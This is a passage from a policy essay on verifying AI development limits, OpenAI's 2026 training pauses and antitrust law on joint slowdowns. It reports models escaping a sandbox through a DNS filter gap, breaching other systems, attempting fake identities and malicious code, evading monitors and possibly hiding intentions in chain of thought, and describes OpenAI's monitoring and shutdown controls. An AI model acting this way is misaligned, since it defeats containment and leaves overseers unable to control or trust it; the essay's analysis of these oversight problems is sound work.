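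Amodo is building a pilot of this kind on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on H100 servers, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes both its successes and failures. Amodo also argues for more of this work in its account of it, but publishing failed tests is a good sign.

Cryptography might one day let a company prove that it ran a particular computation without revealing its model, but that is much further off. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys 20 hardware designs for producing such proofs faster and finds that designers tested only three on machine learning, all with an older type of image-recognition network. The other designs handled at most about a billion constraints, the equations a proof has to satisfy. By comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, performs about ten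 trillion multiplications to process 2,048 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) once.

People could help verify compliance sooner than any of this equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work alongside the three technical methods. They think each of the six could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so anyone cheating would have to evade all of them. But they expect that the technical methods could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, and nobody knows how well the methods that rely on people would work against a small, loyal team.

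Inspection also exposes secrets. The draft treaty would require companies to show inspectors all the code and data for any run above 10²², and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it on site. Inspectors could not take storage devices away but could still remember what they had read. Baker and colleagues prefer devices that analyse the data confidentially and report only whether the company complied. Those devices would also be computers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that verification systems may be very difficult to protect against highly capable AI.

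### Hidden sites and breaches

The table shows how long a secret site would take to complete two training runs, using H100s at 40% of full speed. The column on finding the site follows Scher and colleagues' estimates.

| Hidden chips | Finding the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 90 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 2.5 years |
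| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 25 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | 9.5 months | About 250 years |

A loose cap is therefore much easier to enforce against hidden sites than a strict one. A secret site with 1,000 chips could break the treaty's limit in a month, but it would need 25 years to repeat the example run with today's algorithms. After three years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, it could match that run in 11 months.

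Satellite images, electricity use and financial records can already help to find large data centres. For smaller ones, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips from the start rather than relying on finding rogue sites later.

A country might also break the rules openly, using chips that inspectors have already counted. With 100,000 chips, it could pass a cap of 10²⁶ in only 29 days, so other governments would need to agree on a response before then. Under the draft, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place gives other governments little time to react. If countries dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the rules might need a decade or more to rebuild.

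Governments already have sanctions and export controls but lack an agreed way to decide when to use them. In the draft, surprise inspections need approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. Either country could apparently veto an inspection of itself, although each would keep its own intelligence services. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. This is sensible, but getting those approvals uses up some of the 29 days.

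### Why automated research is harder to limit

A cap on the size of the largest training run would hardly affect automated research, which was what concerned Anthropic and OpenAI most. Researchers usually test ideas on small models before using them in a large one. The computing power in the example could run about 31,000 experiments of 10²² operations each, and a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations would allow all of them.

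The AI agents that design these experiments also need a lot of computing power, but they use it for inference, which means running an existing model. Many proposed checks try to establish that chips are doing inference rather than training. These checks would offer little reassurance about automated research, because an agent writing training code for its successor might produce much the same power readings as one writing software for a bank.

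Scher and colleagues' draft mainly restricts training. They warn that if a model can already do much of the work of AI development, governments will also have to control inference, which is more invasive. They wanted countries to stop before models reached that point. By late 2026 AI was doing a large share of the research at leading companies, so the draft's focus on training may already be out of date.

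The draft would also ban some research directly and check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes this more practical. But a company that uses AI agents for its research needs fewer employees, so fewer people could report a violation.

A rule on automated research could limit the share of a company's computing used for research, or require models to pass certain tests before doing research. Amodo says its equipment might verify which model a company is running, including for internal research. Neither rule would be easy to define. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and AI can do part of each while people do the rest.

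### Measuring the pace

A government also needs to know how fast AI is advancing, both to decide when to act and to see whether a limit is working. The table compares some possible measures.

| Measure | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the largest training run | Inspectors at the data centre | Misses small experiments and better algorithms |
| Share of computing that goes to research | Inspectors who can identify research | Companies could relabel their work |
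| Share of research spending that goes to computing instead of staff | Financial auditors | Also changes with chip prices and salaries |
| Code merged per engineer | Mostly the company itself | Measures quantity, not progress |
| Rate of improvement in models' test scores | Outside testers with access to the models | Shows progress only after it has happened |
| Whether AI could replace the research staff | The company and outside reviewers | Requires a judgement about something nobody has tried |

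Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, because none tracks automation perfectly. They suggest that governments have companies report confidentially how they divide their computing and spending, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. The published totals would show whether the industry was speeding up, but not which company had broken a limit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold based on the last two measures. The threshold is met if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

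Progressing twice as fast means making two years of progress in one. The policy gives the example of developers who normally gain 3× from more computing and 3× from better algorithms each year, or 9× in all. At double speed, they would gain 9 × 9 = 81× in a year. In April, Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold to clarify that a doubling of researchers' productivity does not meet it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic's research and published findings on 5 November 2026 that showed how hard this threshold is to apply. The main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so the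 true figure could be on either side of Anthropic's threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the next day the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the company's overall direction. A law would have to specify which of them counts.

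METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore could not judge for themselves how much AI R&D at Anthropic had accelerated. A government inspector would need to see that evidence and be free to act on it.

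Anthropic's threshold is also not designed to trigger a slowdown. The company plans to respond with stronger security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review. The logs could be very useful to an inspector, but a government would have to add a limit on development.

### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Arms control provides precedents for much of this. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties exchanged lists of their warships, and the American-Soviet treaty of 1974 that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

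The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect, is perhaps the most useful precedent. An AI agreement could likewise start with the data centres that governments can reliably find. Scher and colleagues consider a version that would, in the first ten days, cover sites with more than 100,000 chips and then cover smaller ones, though they worry that this would give countries time to hide chips.

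The comparison fails in some important ways. Unlike a 150-kiloton limit, a computing cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. AI chips also have legitimate commercial uses, so they are more like civilian nuclear power than missiles. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same machines, and a company could quickly switch from one to the other.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has not worked perfectly. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure would be intolerable with superintelligence. A slowdown could survive more cheating, because the other participants would still have gained time. That would not hold if recursive self-improvement let a cheater turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

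Amodo would like to run an AI version of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. American and Chinese engineers might try out sensors in each other's data centres. Both governments would have to want this. Naci Cankaya, who works on verification equipment, does not expect the possibility of verification alone to persuade countries that currently prefer to accelerate. But he argues in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that if leaders did become alarmed, having done the research in advance could be decisive.

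### What a voluntary agreement would need

Companies that agreed to slow down voluntarily would need many of the same tools. They would have to define what they were limiting, measure it and let someone check their reports. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down depends on such checks.

A voluntary agreement among a few American companies could work without a worldwide search for chips. An auditor could start with their cloud contracts, electricity bills and financial accounts. The companies could also open their data centres to inspectors without waiting for a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilot programmes to develop the technology. Such an agreement would still need a way to detect secret projects, but employees who might report them would be easier to reach and protect than workers at a hidden site run by a foreign government.

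Automated research would remain the hardest part, because the best evidence of its speed is also what companies least want rivals to see. Amodo suggests agreeing on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while companies withhold their model weights and training data. For example, an auditor might confirm that the model doing a company's research had passed the agreed tests, without revealing what the research was about.

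## What happened when OpenAI slowed down on its own

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work several times between July and October 2026, although no law or official required it to. These pauses are the first evidence of how voluntary pacing works in practice. Reporters counted them differently. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described the slowdown announced on 18 August as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) called September's pause the second in three months and dated the first to July. The July and August pauses may largely be one slowdown that OpenAI disclosed in stages, since Altman mentioned it on a podcast three weeks before the company gave any details.

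| | After the July breach | Announced in August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and some work on the Astra model | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| **What continued** | Jobs without those abilities | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products | Work on less capable models |
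| **How long** | Varied from job to job | Two weeks for reinforcement learning, with no end date for the largest run | 20 September to 1 October, by OpenAI's dates |
| **Why** | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | The breach, and Astra's possible skill at cyberattacks | A model reached the internet from a training run that should have been offline |

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to restart, and it named no outside body that had confirmed either.

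### The August slowdown

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

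OpenAI published its fuller announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause was probably already over, since OpenAI described it in the past tense. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study how the models behaved. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started or when development would return to its normal pace.

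OpenAI also described a new monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the job.

The monitors use roughly 20% as much computing as the models they watch. With a fixed number of chips, a company could do only about 83% (100/120) as much of the monitored work as before, which over a year is equivalent to stopping that work for two months. The monitoring could therefore slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did, although the company can buy more chips to offset this. The 20% applies only to inference, which in reinforcement learning means the model's attempts at its tasks, and OpenAI said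 the overhead varied a great deal between jobs.

OpenAI said the new security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delays may well have cost more, but outsiders cannot put a price on a training run without knowing what it would have produced.

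### Why OpenAI slowed down

Heath (2026) reported in Time's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. "I think it is a good time to slow down," Altman told him. Altman attributed the decision to research observations that showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*.

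This differs a little from the company's other explanations. The 18 August announcement named the Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber capabilities as the two developments behind the slowdown. But Forlini reported that OpenAI also said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The explanations are compatible, but they suggest different conditions for starting again. Engineers can repair a sandbox in weeks, while showing that a more capable model will behave as its developers intend is an open research problem that might take years to solve fully. OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research systems and monitoring, but said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run.

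OpenAI was also following its own *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal safety group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The rule seems to have had some effect, because OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after reaching them and paused work that fell short. But OpenAI could also change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

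OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after announcing that it might be Critical. On 3 September Altman predicted that companies like his would have to slow releases so that their controls could catch up with their models, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He expected the next generation of models to be "sobering for everybody". It is hard to tell how much the slowdown delayed Astra, but OpenAI was able to pause some of its most advanced work in the summer and still have a new flagship product by the autumn.

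### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was practising search tasks in a training run. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web and have no access to the live internet. The model found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually. That was about five times the half-hour that OpenAI's August procedure gave staff to rule out a false alarm.

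OpenAI then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, because the incident had undermined its safety case. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring had worked, but the model had been able to reach the live internet.

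The company announced the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon's headline links the pause to those websites, but OpenAI's incident report links it to the training run. OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September, the day of the escape. If the company decided on the wider stop only on the 25th, as the news reports suggest, most of the work stopped for about six days, not eleven.

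This pause was shorter than August's but broader. AI agents need tools to write code and run experiments, so a ban on tool use probably interrupted some automated research, which the August pause had not targeted. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped. According to TechSpot, the company planned to train a new one in a fresh run with better alignment, which would lose at least some of the work already done.

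OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. Voluntary pacing is more likely to follow this pattern than to be one long moratorium. A company stops when it finds a problem, fixes it and continues until it finds the next one. But it may not find some problems until they have caused serious harm.

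### Lasting changes

On 28 September, while the training was still paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal for preventing some of these problems. It would require developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, like those for aviation or nuclear power. It called this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

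On 18 November OpenAI set out its lasting safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes them in detail. The safeguards divide a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and use by the public. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

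OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, behind barriers around each task, each virtual machine and the whole computing cluster. It had its strongest models attack these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists some of what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Finding such weaknesses in a test is better than learning of them from another victim, but the results also suggest that OpenAI should not rely on any single barrier.

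After the failed shutdown, OpenAI built a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from 9 November, says the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the models if the system goes down. It works even if researchers haven't included an off switch in their own programs. The 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene, and in September the alert alone took up to 15 minutes. The new system should eliminate most of the two and a half hours that followed, but it can't stop a model whose behaviour nobody has noticed.

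The riskiest stage may be the middle one, when OpenAI's staff begin to use a model for ordinary work and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a large change in risk. Before allowing such use, it requires tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Outsiders also test the most capable models, but only before public release, when the models may already have been in use inside the company for some time.

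These measures create points at which a model must wait if its safeguards are not good enough, but they don't directly limit how fast OpenAI's models improve. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing is less about a fixed delay than about companies giving themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, whether by choice or because they have to. By that definition, OpenAI did pace itself. But if it learned to meet its own standards very quickly, development could be as fast as ever, and the rest of society would not have much more time to prepare.

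### Doubts about checking and motive

When OpenAI announced the August slowdown, it had not yet published its technical report on the breach, and Forlini wrote that without its details it was difficult to say whether the new safeguards were adequate. OpenAI published the report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published their own investigations. In October METR reported that it had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring OpenAI used in July.

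These investigations concerned the breach and the monitoring. They did not establish whether a particular training run had stopped, which a rival would want to know before slowing down. Disclosure by OpenAI is also different from the verification that Anthropic had asked for in June, although OpenAI's announcements may be accurate and the company has since disclosed embarrassing incidents that outsiders might not have discovered.

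The monitors may also be unreliable, because they rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. Forlini noted that Anthropic and others have found that this reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why a model acts. Pachocki replied that OpenAI knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders would need access to the training to judge how well it works.

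Some people suspected that OpenAI had other reasons for slowing down. In a letter on 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders warned the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that senators would act if they did not, and TechSpot wondered how much this had influenced OpenAI's decision. The letter can't have started the slowdown, because Altman had said in July that training was paused, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra three days before the letter. It might help explain why OpenAI publicised the rest of the slowdown when it did.

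OpenAI also needed to keep its researchers. Several of its safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but he told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. A company may lose less by stopping for two weeks than by having to replace the people who know how to make its models safe.

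OpenAI's expected public share sale gave it reasons both to pause and to keep going. A delay might make its growth look weaker to investors, but another hacked company would look worse. Altman told Time that getting AI safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", as ThePrint reported. In November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pauses had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both statements may be sincere, but the pauses are weak evidence of that, because a company that cared only about profit might also have paused after such a public failure. A long, expensive pause over a danger the public had not yet seen would be stronger evidence.

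### Whether rivals followed

On Friday 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report in which it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI did not announce its slowdown until 18 August, so Anthropic was not refusing to join it. But Anthropic did not change its position in response, and maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. Axios called the difference between the companies "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public.

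Some evidence weighed against this. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, though Axios noted that they had not broken out of a sandbox, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. This does not prove that Mythos 5 was less safe, since the models may have faced different tests or different numbers of tests. But it does suggest that the two companies' problems were similar enough that Anthropic's confidence needed more support than its own report.

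Axios added that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but had softened that promise in February. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI's August slowdown did not meet that condition because it involved one company and only part of its training, and Anthropic had no way to check it. Anthropic could therefore continue without breaking its word, which shows that a conditional promise achieves little until there is a way to verify slowdowns.

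Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, do not seem to have announced comparable pauses either. Meta had reason to consider one. In early August it disclosed that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Meta said an independent testing company had misconfigured the test and let the model reach the internet. A company that can attribute an incident to a contractor's mistake is under less pressure to stop training.

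So far, OpenAI's experience offers little support for Geoffrey Irving's idea that if one laboratory stopped, others would find it easier to follow. But it is not a strong test of his idea, because OpenAI stopped to repair its own systems, and rivals could reasonably think theirs did not need the same repairs. Rivals would find it much harder to dismiss a company that stopped all frontier training and said it did so because the whole field had become too dangerous.

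The pauses are also weak evidence of how much a company loses by slowing alone. OpenAI stayed near the front, whereas in the simple version of the race problem, a company that slows alone gets nothing and its rival gets everything. But its pauses were too short and partial to give a rival a decisive lead, which a six-month halt might have done. OpenAI wrote in late August that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities", so a long halt by one company might give up its lead and delay the danger only briefly.

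Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that people who wanted to stay in charge of their civilisation would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. Pachocki favoured a less drastic response but also thought OpenAI's example was not enough. At the August briefing, he said it was important to start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing "across labs and across countries".

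OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI. This is understandable, since holding back would do less good once a competitor had released the same capability. But it also means that the least careful developer could lead a more careful one to weaken its standards.

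## Whether companies may agree to slow down together

OpenAI's pauses did not persuade its rivals to slow down, and in September people inside and outside the industry began calling for the companies to slow down together. A company that slows down alone mainly risks falling behind, but companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking competition law (called antitrust law in the United States), which restricts what rivals may agree on.

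### The calls for a joint slowdown

On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The laboratories would negotiate the framework among themselves, and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators still wanted state, federal and international action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not mention antitrust law, and their request gave the laboratories no protection from it.

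Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist gave a technical reason for slowing down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI was gradually losing its main way of checking its models, which is reading their chain of thought. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which may teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki argued that companies should build more capable systems only as fast as their confidence in safety allows.

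He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until there were "shared safety bars", meaning common standards that a developer must meet before continuing. He wanted these standards to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Alex Bores, one of the five legislators, was sceptical of such warnings from AI companies. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states.

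On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". That week, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might pace its development, possibly with other laboratories, though some of them might not agree. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, which relied on a Bloomberg report, added that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether organising an industry-wide slowdown would be legal.

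Dario Amodei made the most specific request in an essay on Saturday 12 September. He called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, with desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. This access would address a weakness of OpenAI's pauses, which outsiders could not confirm.

Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver, which would let competitors coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. The Next Web's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei’s call to slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the waiver for safety conversations between rivals, which governments would only have to permit, not join. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, described it more broadly as permission to coordinate a slower pace.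 The difference matters because permission to discuss a slowdown does not necessarily include permission to agree on one.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed about the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right".

In another post early on 14 September, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. But he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI*). Deccan Chronicle's report shows that he meant confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. His main example was that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly.

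Altman and Amodei may not have disagreed, although Constantin's headline suggests that Altman had rejected Amodei's approach. A company can write its own safety cases without anyone's permission. Altman did not say that several companies could agree on a slower pace without a waiver, and OpenAI had just asked Congress about that.

### How American law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court has to decide whether the companies made an agreement and, if so, whether it was unreasonable.

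Companies make an agreement when they commit to a common plan, even if they put nothing in writing. A court can infer that commitment from what they said and did. Similar behaviour is not enough by itself, so there is no agreement if Anthropic sees that OpenAI has paused and independently decides to pause too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not merely parallel conduct.

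This rule complicates conditional promises, which are one of the better answers to the race problem. A promise to slow down if others do works best when rivals know the condition, accept it and let each other check that it is being met, but each of those steps makes the promise look more like an agreement.

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without considering the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, which raises prices. An agreement to slow training differs from a typical limit on output because the companies could still sell as much access to their existing models as people wanted. But it would limit how fast their models improved, and competition to make better products is one of the main things antitrust law protects, so a court might still condemn the agreement without considering the companies' reasons.

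Otherwise, the court would apply the "rule of reason", under which the people suing must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for instance by delaying better models. The companies can respond that the agreement also helped competition, perhaps by making products that customers could trust. The people suing can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If they can't, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

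Preventing a catastrophe may not count as a benefit at this stage. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by calling the race too dangerous would be making much the same argument. It might do better to argue that joint safety work produces better products, even if that was not its main reason for slowing down.

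### Three cases

If OpenAI pauses a training run by itself, Section 1 does not apply, because OpenAI has made no agreement with a rival. It can explain the pause publicly, but the legal risk grows if it uses the explanation to invite other companies to pause on particular terms and they publicly accept.

Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI how one of its models escaped a test environment, and OpenAI shares a fix. Neither company has agreed to limit anything, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies could easily explain the benefit. But a detailed report on an unreleased model could also reveal what it can do and when it will be ready, which would help the companies coordinate their releases. They could reduce this risk by sending their findings through an independent body that removed commercial details, and by deciding separately how to respond.

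Even this kind of cooperation carries risk. ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, warned that a private alliance of large companies to protect important internet systems might violate Section 1. The partners planned to share sensitive information and best practices.

The riskiest case is an agreement by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI to delay training their next models by six months. It would be explicit, involve several of the most important competitors, and delay improvements to their main products. Someone suing them could argue that each company had a less restrictive option, which was to delay its own training until its own safeguards were ready. The companies would reply that any company delaying alone would fall too far behind the others. That argument amounts to saying that competition makes them unsafe, so the court might refuse to consider it.

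Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Suppose the delay made the four companies' chatbots worth $1 a month less to each of 20 million subscribers. Over six months the subscribers would lose $120 million, so the companies would owe $360 million, and a court could make any one of them pay all of it. Companies of this size could afford that, but business customers might sue too.

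In the simple version of the race problem, fear of lawsuits has the same effect as an outsider that keeps racing. If this fear lowers each company's payoff by an average of 1 point in every round in which they slow together, the slowdown holds only if the companies value the next round at least two thirds as much as the current one, instead of one third as much without the fear.

### Ways to reduce the legal risk

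The table compares the main ways companies could slow down, or prepare to, that carry less legal risk than a private agreement to delay training.

| | What rivals agree on | Who has to act | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone** | Nothing | One company | Section 1 does not apply |
| **Shared safety standards** | Tests or safeguards | Companies or a standards body | Courts usually weigh benefits against harms |
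| **Joint lobbying** | What to ask of the government | Companies | Strong for the request itself, but not for a private slowdown in the meantime |
| **Agency guidance** | A plan they describe to officials | The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Shows whether officials are likely to object, but does not bind private plaintiffs |
| **Statutory exemption** | Whatever the law permits | Congress | Can stop both government and private cases |

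Joint lobbying has strong protection from antitrust liability because companies have a right to petition the government, even for a law that would limit competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore both endorse the employees' letter in July with little antitrust risk. Their legal position would have been much weaker if they had agreed to start slowing down while they waited for an answer.

Shared standards can slow development without setting its pace. If every company had to produce a safety case before a large training run, each could still move as quickly as it could meet the standard. Pachocki meant something close to this by shared safety bars, and Altman also thought that shared industry standards would lead to better outcomes. The legal risk would rise if the companies chose a standard that none of them could meet for a year, or one that smaller competitors could not afford.

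Just before leaving office, the Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked the public what should replace them, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that usually opposes regulation, asked for clear "safe harbors" for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning conditions under which companies can expect officials not to object. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

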